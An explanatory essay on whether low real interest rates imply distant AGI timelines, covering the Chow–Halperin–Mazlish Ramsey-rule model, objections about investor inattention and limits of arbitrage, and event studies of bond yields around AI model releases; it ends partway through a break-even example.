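# Objections to inferring AGI timelines from real interest rates: investor inattention, limits of arbitrage and concentrated gains

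## Why would low real interest rates suggest that AGI is far off?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental work. Most forecasts of when it will arrive rely on surveys of AI researchers or trends in computing power. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using the bond market instead, in a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. They argued that people who expected AGI soon would save less, which would make long-term real interest rates high. Rates were low, so either AGI was a long way off or investors were making a very large mistake.

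The argument is about "transformative AI", a term used almost interchangeably with AGI in this debate. It means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines two cases. Aligned transformative AI does what people want and raises world GDP growth above 30% a year, while unaligned AI drives humanity extinct. AI that doubled growth to 4% would fit neither definition and would move interest rates far less.

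### What a real interest rate measures

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of the year. The real rate on an ordinary bond is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much inflation its buyers expected. Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. The principal of the US version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), rises with consumer prices, so the yield is already a real rate. The Treasury calculates these yields from market quotations for maturities of 5 to 30 years and publishes them in its *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026).

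On 4 August 2026, an ordinary 10-year Treasury bond yielded 4.63% and an inflation-linked one yielded 2.40%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The 2.23-point gap is roughly the yearly inflation that investors expected over the decade, though it also reflects premiums for risk and for bonds that are harder to sell.

A bond's yield moves in the opposite direction from its price. If people want to save less, they buy fewer bonds, so prices fall and buyers earn a higher yield.

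### The Ramsey rule

Why would people save less if they expected transformative AI? Economists start from consumption smoothing, the preference for steady spending over time. Someone who will be rich next year has little reason to scrimp now, and someone who will be dead next year has even less. The Ramsey rule puts both motives in one line:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ covers impatience and the risk of death, and σ measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption.

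The rule gives the interest rate at which a saver is indifferent between spending a dollar today and getting 1 + r dollars next year. Next year's dollars are worth about ρ less to her because she is impatient and might not live to spend them. If she will also be richer by g, an extra dollar will matter about σg less. If the interest rate does not make up for both losses, she and everyone like her would rather spend now or borrow. But a whole economy cannot spend next year's output today, so the rate rises until people are willing to wait.

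Chow and colleagues give an example with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. At 2% growth, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. At 30% growth, the threshold for aligned transformative AI, it is 1% + 30% = 31%. No real rate in their data had passed 5%. They calculate the 31% as if everyone were certain of the growth, which nobody would be, and their fuller model drops that assumption.

The risk of extinction affects real interest rates through ρ. Suppose a person thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and otherwise expects her income to stay the same. At a real rate of zero, she should borrow eagerly. If she borrows $10, she repays $10 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, which is $5 on average. Borrowing looks cheap to her until the rate reaches 100%, when she would repay $20 if humanity survives, or $10 on average.

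The argument that catastrophic risk raises real interest rates applies only to extinction, because people have less reason to save if no one will be left to spend their savings. The risk of a catastrophe that leaves people alive but poor lowers rates, because people save more for bad times they expect to live through.

The prospect of either growth or extinction would raise the real rate, so a forecaster can interpret it without first deciding whether AI will turn out well. Stock prices don't have this advantage. Aligned AI might raise company profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. Unaligned AI would make shares worthless.

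### The January 2023 model

To get a number from the rule, Chow and colleagues took the chance of transformative AI in each year from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose forecasts start from the computing power of the human brain. Smoothed, her 2022 estimates came to 2% a year until 2030, then 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. Chow and colleagues put the chance that the AI would be unaligned at 15%, the median estimate of the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. They assumed that aligned AI would raise growth to 30% a year from then on, that unaligned AI would cause extinction, and that the economy would otherwise grow at 1.8% a year. They kept σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01.

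The model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon if there is no chance of transformative AI, and a 30-year rate of 5.9% if Cotra's probabilities are used. The actual US 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

The effect is only three points, despite the 31%, because a 30-year bond is valuable mainly if transformative AI has not arrived by the time the bond matures. Compounding Cotra's yearly probabilities gives about a 37% chance of that. If arrival always meant extinction, a promise to pay in 2052 would have value only in that 37% of cases. Spread over 30 years, this discount adds about 3.5 points to the 2.8% baseline, which matches the 6.3% the model gives when all transformative AI is unaligned. The figure is only slightly lower, at 5.8%, when all of it is aligned, because after years of 30% growth an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to people.

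Timing matters far more than alignment, as the model's other runs make plain:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's estimate) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The argument is strongest for the bottom rows. If investors in early 2023 had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, 30-year real rates should have been 13 percentage points higher, and no such rise was visible. The top row's increase of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move bond yields. A low rate is therefore strong evidence against the market expecting AI within a few years, but hardly any evidence against it giving AI a 10% chance over two decades.

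The model also overestimates the rate without AI, predicting 2.8% when the actual rate is 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed this to the model's simplicity (it leaves out precautionary saving, for example) and asked readers to focus on how much AI changes the rate rather than on its level. When they added a 20% chance that the economy would stagnate by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raised the rate by 2.1 points.

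### Longer timelines or market error

Low real interest rates show only what investors seem to expect, not when AGI will come. Inferring the second from the first requires the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that asset prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can profit systematically by trading on it. An efficient price can still turn out to be wrong, but under the hypothesis no one can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low.

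The case for trusting market prices rests mostly on incentives, since traders who spot a wrong price can profit until it is corrected. Chow and colleagues also offer anecdotes. After the first public news of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% while those of companies producing other radioactive metals had stayed flat, and he correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew that fact. Forecasting a technology decades before anyone has built it is harder for a market, and Chow and colleagues list tests of long-range market forecasts as work still to be done.

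Any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to define the right price, a point credited to the economist Eugene Fama. Low real rates might therefore mean that investors expect no transformative AI, or that the Ramsey rule is a poor guide to how investors would behave if they did expect it.

They therefore concluded that either markets are efficient and people should lengthen their timelines, or markets are wrong, rates are too low, and anyone who knows better could bet on a rise or borrow cheaply. They leaned towards efficiency. To the question of whether low rates should change a reader's mind about very short timelines, they answered "Probably!" They called the argument the best available "outside view" evidence, which needs no detailed theory of how AI will develop, but said it was only one model to consider among others. They were firmer about timelines under ten years,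 writing that markets were "decisively rejecting" them.

### Do real rates track growth?

If the Ramsey rule describes actual bond markets, high real rates should come before high growth. Chow and colleagues plotted real yields on inflation-linked bonds against GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Their British data began in 1985 and their American data in 1999. The Canadian and Australian series, which began in 1991 and 1995, allowed only the 10-year comparison. Higher real yields were associated with higher later growth. Taken at face value, the fitted line predicted growth of 2.6% a year from the US 10-year real rate of 1.6%, and 0.7% from the UK's rate of −0.2%. Nominal bond yields in 39 countries since 1954 showed a similar relationship with nominal GDP growth, though Chow and colleagues considered this weaker evidence.

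The post includes no statistical tests and acknowledges why its plots might mislead: the periods overlap, the four economies move together, and the data don't separate cause from effect. A critic on the forum used these concerns to offer two rival explanations. The first is that rates and growth both drifted down over these decades, so the many observations may amount to little more than two downward trends. The second is that demand for capital may drive both, even if savers foresee nothing. When new technology opens up good investments, firms compete for loans and rates rise, and growth follows because the investments pay off.

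In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues answer part of this. They compare changes in surveyed growth forecasts with changes in real rates, which guards against a shared drift better than comparing levels does. They also use bursts of valuable patents as a source of news about growth, and build real rates for 89 countries from professional forecasts of inflation. The link holds in all of these tests. Demand for capital is harder to rule out, since a burst of valuable patents would also give firms a reason to borrow. An AI boom would raise rates under either explanation, but the timing would differ. Consumption smoothing raises them as soon as people expect the boom, whereas investment demand raises them once firms start to build, so the warning would come much later.

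Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list several earlier studies that found only a modest link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. They note that these studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The shorter horizon could well explain why the results differ, because high real rates slow the economy over a year or two, which makes the link negative.

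There is no comparable record for extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, though neither involves an interest rate.

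### Real yields since 2022

The 30-year US real yield rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end. Chow and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to have caused that jump and pointed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The yield then rose further, to 2.31% on 21 November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2024), and 2.66% for April 2026, according to its monthly series of the same name (2026). The Federal Reserve's figure for 4 August 2026 was 2.96%. The 10-year real yield, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.40% on that day and about 2.9% by the start of October.

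AI does appear in explanations of the high real yields of 2026, but mostly because AI companies are borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real yields across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*, put bond sales by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at nearly $220 billion for the year to date, against $108 billion in all of 2025. That is small compared with a US budget deficit of about $1.9 trillion. The article also cited strong growth and expected rate rises by central banks. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) questions the borrowing explanation because AI companies' bonds have begun to trade more like ordinary corporate debt and so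 compete less directly with Treasuries. When yields jumped again in September, Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, blamed renewed fear of inflation and a strong report on the economy.

Only one of these accounts includes an attempt to separate AI borrowing from AI expectations. In The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and some 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains. By that estimate, expectations of AI-driven growth accounted for roughly a seventh of the rise. Inflation and government deficits accounted for most of it. Such estimates depend heavily on method, and specialists disagree even about whether some forces raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe Federal Reserve policymakers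 as divided over how AI affects the natural rate of interest, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

The level of the yield cannot settle whether AGI is far off, as the 2023 model illustrates. At 2.96%, the 30-year real yield of August 2026 was almost exactly the model's value for a world with no prospect of transformative AI. Yet it was also nearly 1.4 points above its level at the end of 2022, and in the model a rise of 1.1 points corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI, which no one can observe. Andrews and Farboodi point out that AI could also lower yields, because uncertainty about the future encourages precautionary saving and good news about AI could make government debt look safer. Gains that go mostly to a few people could also lower yields.

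## Can bond prices say anything about AGI if few investors think about it?

Any inference about AGI from the 30-year yield assumes that bond traders have some view of AGI. Many early readers of the January 2023 post doubted this, raising two objections that need different answers. Some argued that traders had never considered transformative AI, so bond prices did not reflect any opinion about it. Others accepted that a few investors expected it but thought that everyone else had far more money.

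### Traders with no opinion

A long comment on the EA Forum and LessWrong made the first objection by comparing bonds with shares. The commenter argued that the stock market predicts company success well because many traders study companies' products, customers and managers, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. The commenter doubted that anyone had done similar work on AGI and bonds. They expected a search of trading firms' internal messages to find no estimates of how AI timelines affect interest rates, and thought any trader who had made one would control too little money to affect bond prices.

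If few investors think about AGI, low rates don't show that investors expect it to be far off. Investors who have never heard of AGI will pay the same for a bond as investors who have studied it and concluded that it isn't near, but only the second group's price is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

One defender replied that the difference hardly matters. If AGI is near, both groups are passing up large profits, so people have a strong incentive to look for probabilities they have ignored. Chow and colleagues added that the objection "proves too much". Anyone who bets against a price believes that others have missed something and relies on them noticing it eventually. If inattention meant they never would, nobody should ever bet on a market correcting itself. Chow and colleagues asked the critics to explain why AGI was different, especially in government bonds, which are among the most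 heavily traded assets in the world.

A trader who expects a company to beat its profit forecasts finds out within months whether they were right, while a forecast of AGI in 2045 may go untested for decades. Halperin accepted part of this point in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025). He said that markets do worse on distant events. For example, four years before a presidential election, hopeless candidates can have surprisingly good odds because betting against them ties up money for so long. He therefore found market prices most useful as evidence against very short timelines. The "proves too much" reply is likewise much stronger for AGI within five years than for AGI within thirty.

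Chow and colleagues also denied that investors were ignoring AGI. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. These examples show that at least some people in finance had a probability in mind. But Wood and Son are known for buying technology companies, and neither example involves bonds.

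Investors who know about AGI may also not trade on it. One reader pointed out that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. Another replied that the firm does not make years-long bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

### Believers with too little money

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the second objection. He argued that anyone who already knew that most rich and influential people did not expect AGI soon would learn nothing from market prices that implied the same. Chow and colleagues strongly disagreed. They replied that a market price, unlike an opinion poll, can be right even when most people are wrong, because the best-informed people have the most to gain from trading. Shah asked them to describe a world in which hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires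 mostly dismissed AGI but prices still predicted it. He asked why the majority, with more money, wouldn't take the other side of every trade.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who was himself investing on the expectation of AGI, argued that investors who expected AGI soon would buy shares in chip, cloud and AI companies, which he considered a much more profitable bet than one on interest rates. If these investors had $1 trillion, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries at current prices, and a larger group of investors would willingly sell to them as prices rose. He thought the money actually invested on this view was probably less than $1 trillion. On his account, a growing belief in AGI would affect share prices first, and bond yields might hardly move.

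Chow and colleagues answered that prices can change without much trading. When news changes everyone's mind at once, sellers raise their asking prices. The no-trade theorem in economics extends this to private information. If traders are rational and start from the same beliefs, an offer to buy suggests that the buyer knows something, so the others raise their valuations instead of selling. Shulman did not dispute the theorem, but he argued that investors who dismiss AGI would not treat a believer's offer as information. They would think the share was overpriced and sell it. He seems to be right, because the theorem assumes that traders agree on what news means, and here they don't.

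Shulman also cited the betting that followed the 2020 US presidential election as a precedent. Partisan bettors kept the odds of Donald Trump overturning the result too high, even though better-informed people were betting heavily against them. Chow and colleagues objected that some betting sites cap the size of bets and that government bond markets are much larger. Shulman replied that the same mispricing had appeared on cryptocurrency betting sites without caps. He conceded that a rule of siding with whoever has more money at stake would favour longer timelines, but he rejected the rule in this case because of his own assessment of AI.

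Part of the dispute is about whose beliefs set a price. On the podcast, Halperin said that the marginal trader's do, meaning someone who is indifferent between buying and selling, and that this trader is probably better informed than average. He gave a similar answer to the economists Benzell and Fradkin in *Basil Halperin* (2026). Fradkin objected that the marginal trader should have middling beliefs. Halperin replied that economists have surprisingly little theory about markets in which investors disagree, but that prices should roughly reflect an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and perhaps also by willingness to take risks.

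A wealth-weighted average supports Shah and Shulman. Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and everyone else gives it no chance. In the 2023 model, if everyone shared the first group's beliefs, the 30-year real rate would be 13 percentage points higher. Weighting those beliefs by the group's 5% share of wealth reduces the increase to roughly 0.65 points. The calculation is crude, but an increase that small would be hard to notice among the other influences on yields.

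### The Covid-19 comparison

Commenters on both sides used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how quickly markets react to an unfamiliar danger. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, which one critic thought was weeks late. An EA Forum user had urged readers on 26 January to take the new virus seriously, and by 6 February the critic's household was discussing what to stock up on.

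A defender of the market replied that the Dow Jones index had stopped rising in early January and crashed three weeks before the general public became alarmed around 12 March. The forum's readers had also not been as far ahead as they remembered. In a mid-January forecasting tournament among people from the same circles, only one participant thought that the virus would probably kill more than 10,000 people. Another commenter had found that discussion on LessWrong took off about a week after the crash began, and that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. The crash therefore coincided with the first clear evidence of international spread.

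Even the critic agreed that in early February most people they knew still expected containment to succeed. But a substantial chance of failure should already have lowered prices somewhat, so the market may well have reacted late, by about three and a half weeks counting from the forum post. A delay that short hardly matters for a bond that matures in 30 years.

Covid-19 was an easy case, though, because everyone knew what a pandemic was and new case counts arrived daily. If investors wait for equally concrete evidence of AGI, yields will give little warning. Fradkin told Halperin that he could hardly imagine investors expecting 30% growth before other economic statistics had made it obvious. Halperin answered that interest rates should still rise before wages fall, because wages will respond only once the technology exists.

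### Investor attention since 2023

Halperin told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, but that the idea was now spreading quickly. His main example was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with him had inspired the 2023 post and who had since started a hedge fund with Shulman. The fund reportedly held $1.5 billion and had returned 47%, but its holdings were equal to less than 0.01% of the roughly $17 trillion of Treasury bonds in private hands at the time of the post. Halperin expected interest rates to rise once bond traders caught on. He also said that banks and consultancies had, on average, barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts, and he was "substantially more bullish" on transformative AI than the market was.

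When Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Halperin, the 10-year real yield was 1.8% and the 30-year was 2.6%. He said that a further rise of one percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested". By October 2026 the 10-year yield had risen by about that much, although inflation and government borrowing probably explain most of the increase.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

If nobody who trades long-term bonds thinks about AI, yields should behave the same way around the release of a major AI model as at any other time. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their sample covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them often overlap. To deal with this, they estimated a regression:

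Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ · 1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in a bond's yield on day t, and τ is a release date. The indicator 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t falls j trading days after a release (or before it, if j is negative) and 0 otherwise. The coefficient αⱼ is the typical change in the yield on that day, and εₜ is the part of the change that the releases do not explain. A day that falls between two releases counts towards both. The total change is the sum of the coefficients from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after.

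Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before it. News may have leaked, since outside testers had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than expected, and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

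Two tests assess whether these results could be due to chance. The first compares them with results for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. The second keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test doesn't assume that laboratories choose release dates independently, but it leaves out the last eight dates because there is too little data after them. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect and each test's assumptions held. They are adjusted for the number of bonds in the study.

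| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for the faster-progress releases is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one. If there is no reason to prefer either period, doubling the smaller p-value corrects for testing both. This gives 0.014 for the random dates and 0.060 for the time shift, which is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

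The pattern does not depend on any one release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The collapse alone could have moved yields. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates removes the statistical significance, but yields still fall. The result for long-term bonds also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the comparison dates are central bank meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions instead of random days.

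Treasury trading volumes showed no unusual pattern around the releases, which fits Chow and colleagues' point that prices can move without much trading. Nvidia's share price showed no clear response either. This is more puzzling, because Nvidia makes the chips that several of the laboratories use, and one might expect its shares to react before government bonds do.

### What the falling yields imply

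These results are reasonable evidence against complete inattention. Some people whose trades affect long-term bonds seem to respond to AI news, or to something that regularly happens at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but their definition of transformative AI is looser than that of Chow and colleagues. It covers any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, with no threshold of 30% growth.

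The results do not show that investors have a 30-year forecast of AGI. A fall of 0.1 points after a release shows that opinions changed, but not whether investors think AGI has a 2% chance or a 40% chance. Traders can also affect a 30-year yield without any view about 2050. For example, someone might buy a 30-year bond only because they expect AI to reduce inflation. Long-term ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which is some evidence of this. A change in the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance could not have caused that relative rise by itself, since both kinds of bond would be worthless in either case.

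The direction of the yield changes is a bigger problem for the original argument, which predicts that faster AI progress will raise real rates. But yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, and over the shorter period they tended to fall more around releases that brought the forecast date of AGI closer.

In the first version of the study, in *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) took this to mean that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimates of existential risk, or both. The size of the estimated declines makes that hard to believe. In the simple model of the July 2026 version, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the decline in the chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.93 points, about as much as the 2% to 4%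 yearly chance of transformative AI that Chow and colleagues took from Cotra. Investors would have had to share Cotra's timelines in 2022 and then largely abandon them while the models improved. But the low rates of 2022 suggested that investors had never held such beliefs.

Andrews and Farboodi now consider the falls in yields compatible with rising growth expectations, for example if most of the gains go to people who do not set the price of safe bonds. They also tentatively suggest that yields did not rise around the slower-progress releases because these were also good news, though less so than the faster-progress ones. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around each faster-progress release and 0.5 points around each slower-progress one.

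### Open and closed models

The four laboratories' flagship models are all closed, so outsiders cannot download them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 for open ones. Inflation-linked yields showed the same pattern with smaller changes. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

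The gap between open and closed releases is more robust than the rise around open releases, which he could not distinguish from the general trend in some of his checks. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back. This does not flatly contradict their finding, because his sample mixes open and closed models and his estimates for the finer subgroups are very imprecise.

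Björkegren's results weaken the case that bond traders are reacting to the prospect of AGI itself. The Metaculus date for general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed model releases, so if traders had been responding only to the expected arrival of AGI, yields should have moved in the same direction after both. Open models were usually less capable than the best closed ones, but capability did not explain the difference in yields. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people, or that open models may lead more firms to borrow and invest.

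## Could investors who expect AGI profit by correcting bond prices?

If bond traders are wrong about AGI, someone who knows better should be able to profit from the mistake, and their trades should help correct it. Chow and colleagues suggested shorting long-term US government bonds. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If yields have risen in the meantime, the replacement costs less, and the short seller keeps the difference, minus a borrowing fee and any interest owed to the lender.

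### The proposed trade

One of their examples was LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked Treasuries. It had a duration of 20 years, so its price would fall by roughly 20% for each percentage point that yields rose. Cotra's timelines implied a rise of about three points, which would lower the price by about 60%. Investors who didn't want to short anything themselves could buy TTT, a fund that moves three times as much as long-term Treasuries each day, in the opposite direction. Those Treasuries had a duration of 18 years, so the same rise would earn investors 3 × 18 × 3 = 162%.

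Chow and colleagues said these were first-order approximations. The 60% is too high, because each further rise in yields takes a percentage off an already lower price. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise in the yield from 1.6% to 4.6% lowers the price by about 44%. The return on TTT also depends on the path of yields, because the fund resets its position daily. A commenter on the January 2023 post *AGI and the EMH* pointed out that 20-year yields had risen by about one percentage point between January 2019 and January 2023, but TTT had lost about 20%. In 2022 alone, when yields rose steeply, TTT gained 150%.

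To estimate losses across the whole market, Chow and colleagues started from the $17 trillion of Treasuries in private hands. These had an average duration of about 4 years, so a rise of three percentage points in yields would reduce their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for 55% of this sensitivity to yields, so if only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1 trillion. These are bondholders' losses, and short sellers would gain only on the bonds they had shorted.

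Investors who short bond funds would also have to pay to borrow the shares while they wait for yields to rise. One reader found that borrowing LTPZ shares cost 7% a year, and another, in the LessWrong discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, saw rates of 4% to 6.44%. Futures are cheaper, but the return still depends on how soon yields rise. One commenter estimated that a two-percentage-point rise would earn about 1.4% a year before fees if it took 20 years, and 7.4% a year if it took five.

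The LessWrong reader tried for nearly two months to bet on short-term interest rates through a December 2032 futures contract. He kept lowering his price but found no buyer, so he settled for contracts ending in 2029. Some long-range bets on interest rates are hard to place, even though government bonds may be among the most heavily traded assets in the world.

### Limits of arbitrage

Economists studied such obstacles, which they call "limits of arbitrage", long before the AGI debate. In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys something in one market and sells the same thing for more in another, without capital or risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explained why real trades can require capital and carry risk, using the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds that cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the London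 contract and sells the Frankfurt one will profit once the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange demands another 5,000 marks, and a trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss.

The problem is worse for people who manage other people's money. Clients who don't understand the trade see only the loss, and may conclude that the manager is incompetent. Shleifer and Vishny's model includes this reaction:

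F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

Managers start with F₁ and invest D₁ of it in an underpriced asset. The asset's price then moves from p₁ to p₂, and F₂ is the money they have left to manage. If a = 1, they lose only what the trade lost. If a is greater than 1, clients also withdraw money. For example, if managers have invested all of their 100, the price falls by 10%, and a = 3, the trade loses 10 and clients withdraw another 20. The managers then have only 70 left when the asset is at its cheapest. Managers who short an overpriced asset face the same problem when its price rises.

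Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, model traders who discover a mispricing one by one, without knowing how many others already know. The price corrects only once enough of them trade, and holding a position costs money until then, so each trader delays. The delay grows with the holding costs and with how much traders disagree about when the correction will come. Traders also have a reason to ignore important information if everyone else does. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, add that a news event can have an outsized effect on prices by getting everyone to trade at once.

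Some traders get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage* reports on short sellers with little capital who find overvalued companies, reveal their findings, and profit as the price corrects. A defender of the bond trade similarly suggested placing the bet and then telling everyone about AGI. But the arguments for short timelines were already public, and they are much harder to check than a claim about a company's accounts.

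### Jakob's backward induction

In both the 1997 and the 2002 model, the price is certain to reach its true value eventually, and the profit is still worth having when it does. In April 2023, an EA Forum user called Jakob argued that neither holds for AGI. His post, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, accepted the premise that transformative AI would bring either extinction or enormous, widely shared wealth. Extra money would be worth very little after either outcome, so a short seller would benefit only if yields rose beforehand, with enough time left to spend the profit.

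Jakob used backward induction, reasoning from the last day to the first, to argue that investors can't rely on selling the position to someone else before AGI arrives. Patient investors would pay almost $100 today for a machine that was certain to pay out $100 plus compensation for the wait, even if they didn't know the date. But if the machine pays out on the day after transformative AI arrives, its owner on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody who understands this will buy it then. Someone who bought it a day earlier would therefore be stuck with it, and the same reasoning applies to every day before that. The machine is worthless today unless its owner can find a buyer who hasn't thought this through.

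An investor who bets on rising yields could be right about AGI and still lose money. The bet pays off only if most consumers realise that AGI is close well before it arrives, and respond by saving less. They might save more instead if they feared losing their jobs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, made a similar argument in the comments. He wrote that investors profit from foresight because something eventually happens that everyone agrees on. Someone who bets early on a pandemic, for example, profits once it is obvious that there is one. Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, and he thought it very unlikely that everyone would see extinction coming two years ahead, so a professional trader who bet on it would either lose their job or die before the bet paid off.

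One defender of the trade replied that a short position is like a cheap loan, because you receive money now and never have to repay it if the world ends. This works for a loan, but short sellers usually can't spend what they receive. As Abreu and Brunnermeier explain, the proceeds stay in a margin account, and short sellers have to add money of their own. A short position is therefore more like Jakob's machine than a loan.

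The weaker part of his argument is the premise that money loses nearly all its value. One commenter suggested that even in a world of trillionaires, some people would want to be quadrillionaires. If the profit is worth something on the last day, it is worth something on every earlier day too, and the induction fails. Jakob replied that his critics could not both make this objection and defend the original argument, in which real rates rise because people expect extra money to matter less after AGI. The more value money keeps, the weaker that argument becomes. In the discussion of the later *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant guessed that most investors who expected an AI boom would expect extra money to matter less to them. That supports the original argument but also makes the short position less attractive.

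### No chance to build up profits

Another commenter argued that markets usually correct themselves because investors with better information profit repeatedly. Their capital grows and other people copy them, until enough money backs the idea to move the price. AGI may allow only one or two such rounds. If yields stayed flat for 15 years and rose only in the last five years before AGI, the investors who were right would have no profits to reinvest and no successful record for others to copy during those 15 years.

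Few professionals can wait that long. A trader at a large hedge fund wrote that interest rate markets rarely price in even known events more than a year or two ahead. Over ten years, a war or a pandemic could ruin the position of someone who was right about AI. Pension funds hold bonds for decades, but they do so to cover future pensions, and their managers have to plan for payments after 2045 even if the world might end before then. The industry also earns no fees from telling clients to spend their savings.

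The trader also expected the Federal Reserve to resist if speculation about distant growth pushed up long-term rates. Higher rates would reduce borrowing, so the Fed would cut its own rate and buy bonds until the speculators lost. This is plausible if yields rise before anyone spends more. But if consumers were already spending freely because they expected to be rich, holding rates down would cause inflation, and the Fed would have good reason to let them rise.

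### When the bet breaks even

A simple example makes these objections comparable. Suppose an investor shorts $100 of bonds, and there is a probability q that yields rise by three points while she still has years left to use the money. If that happens, she gains $60, using Chow and colleagues' approximation. Holding the position costs her $10 in every case, about two years of borrowing fees at 5%. Her expected profit is 60q − 10, so she breaks even at q = 1/6, or about 17%.

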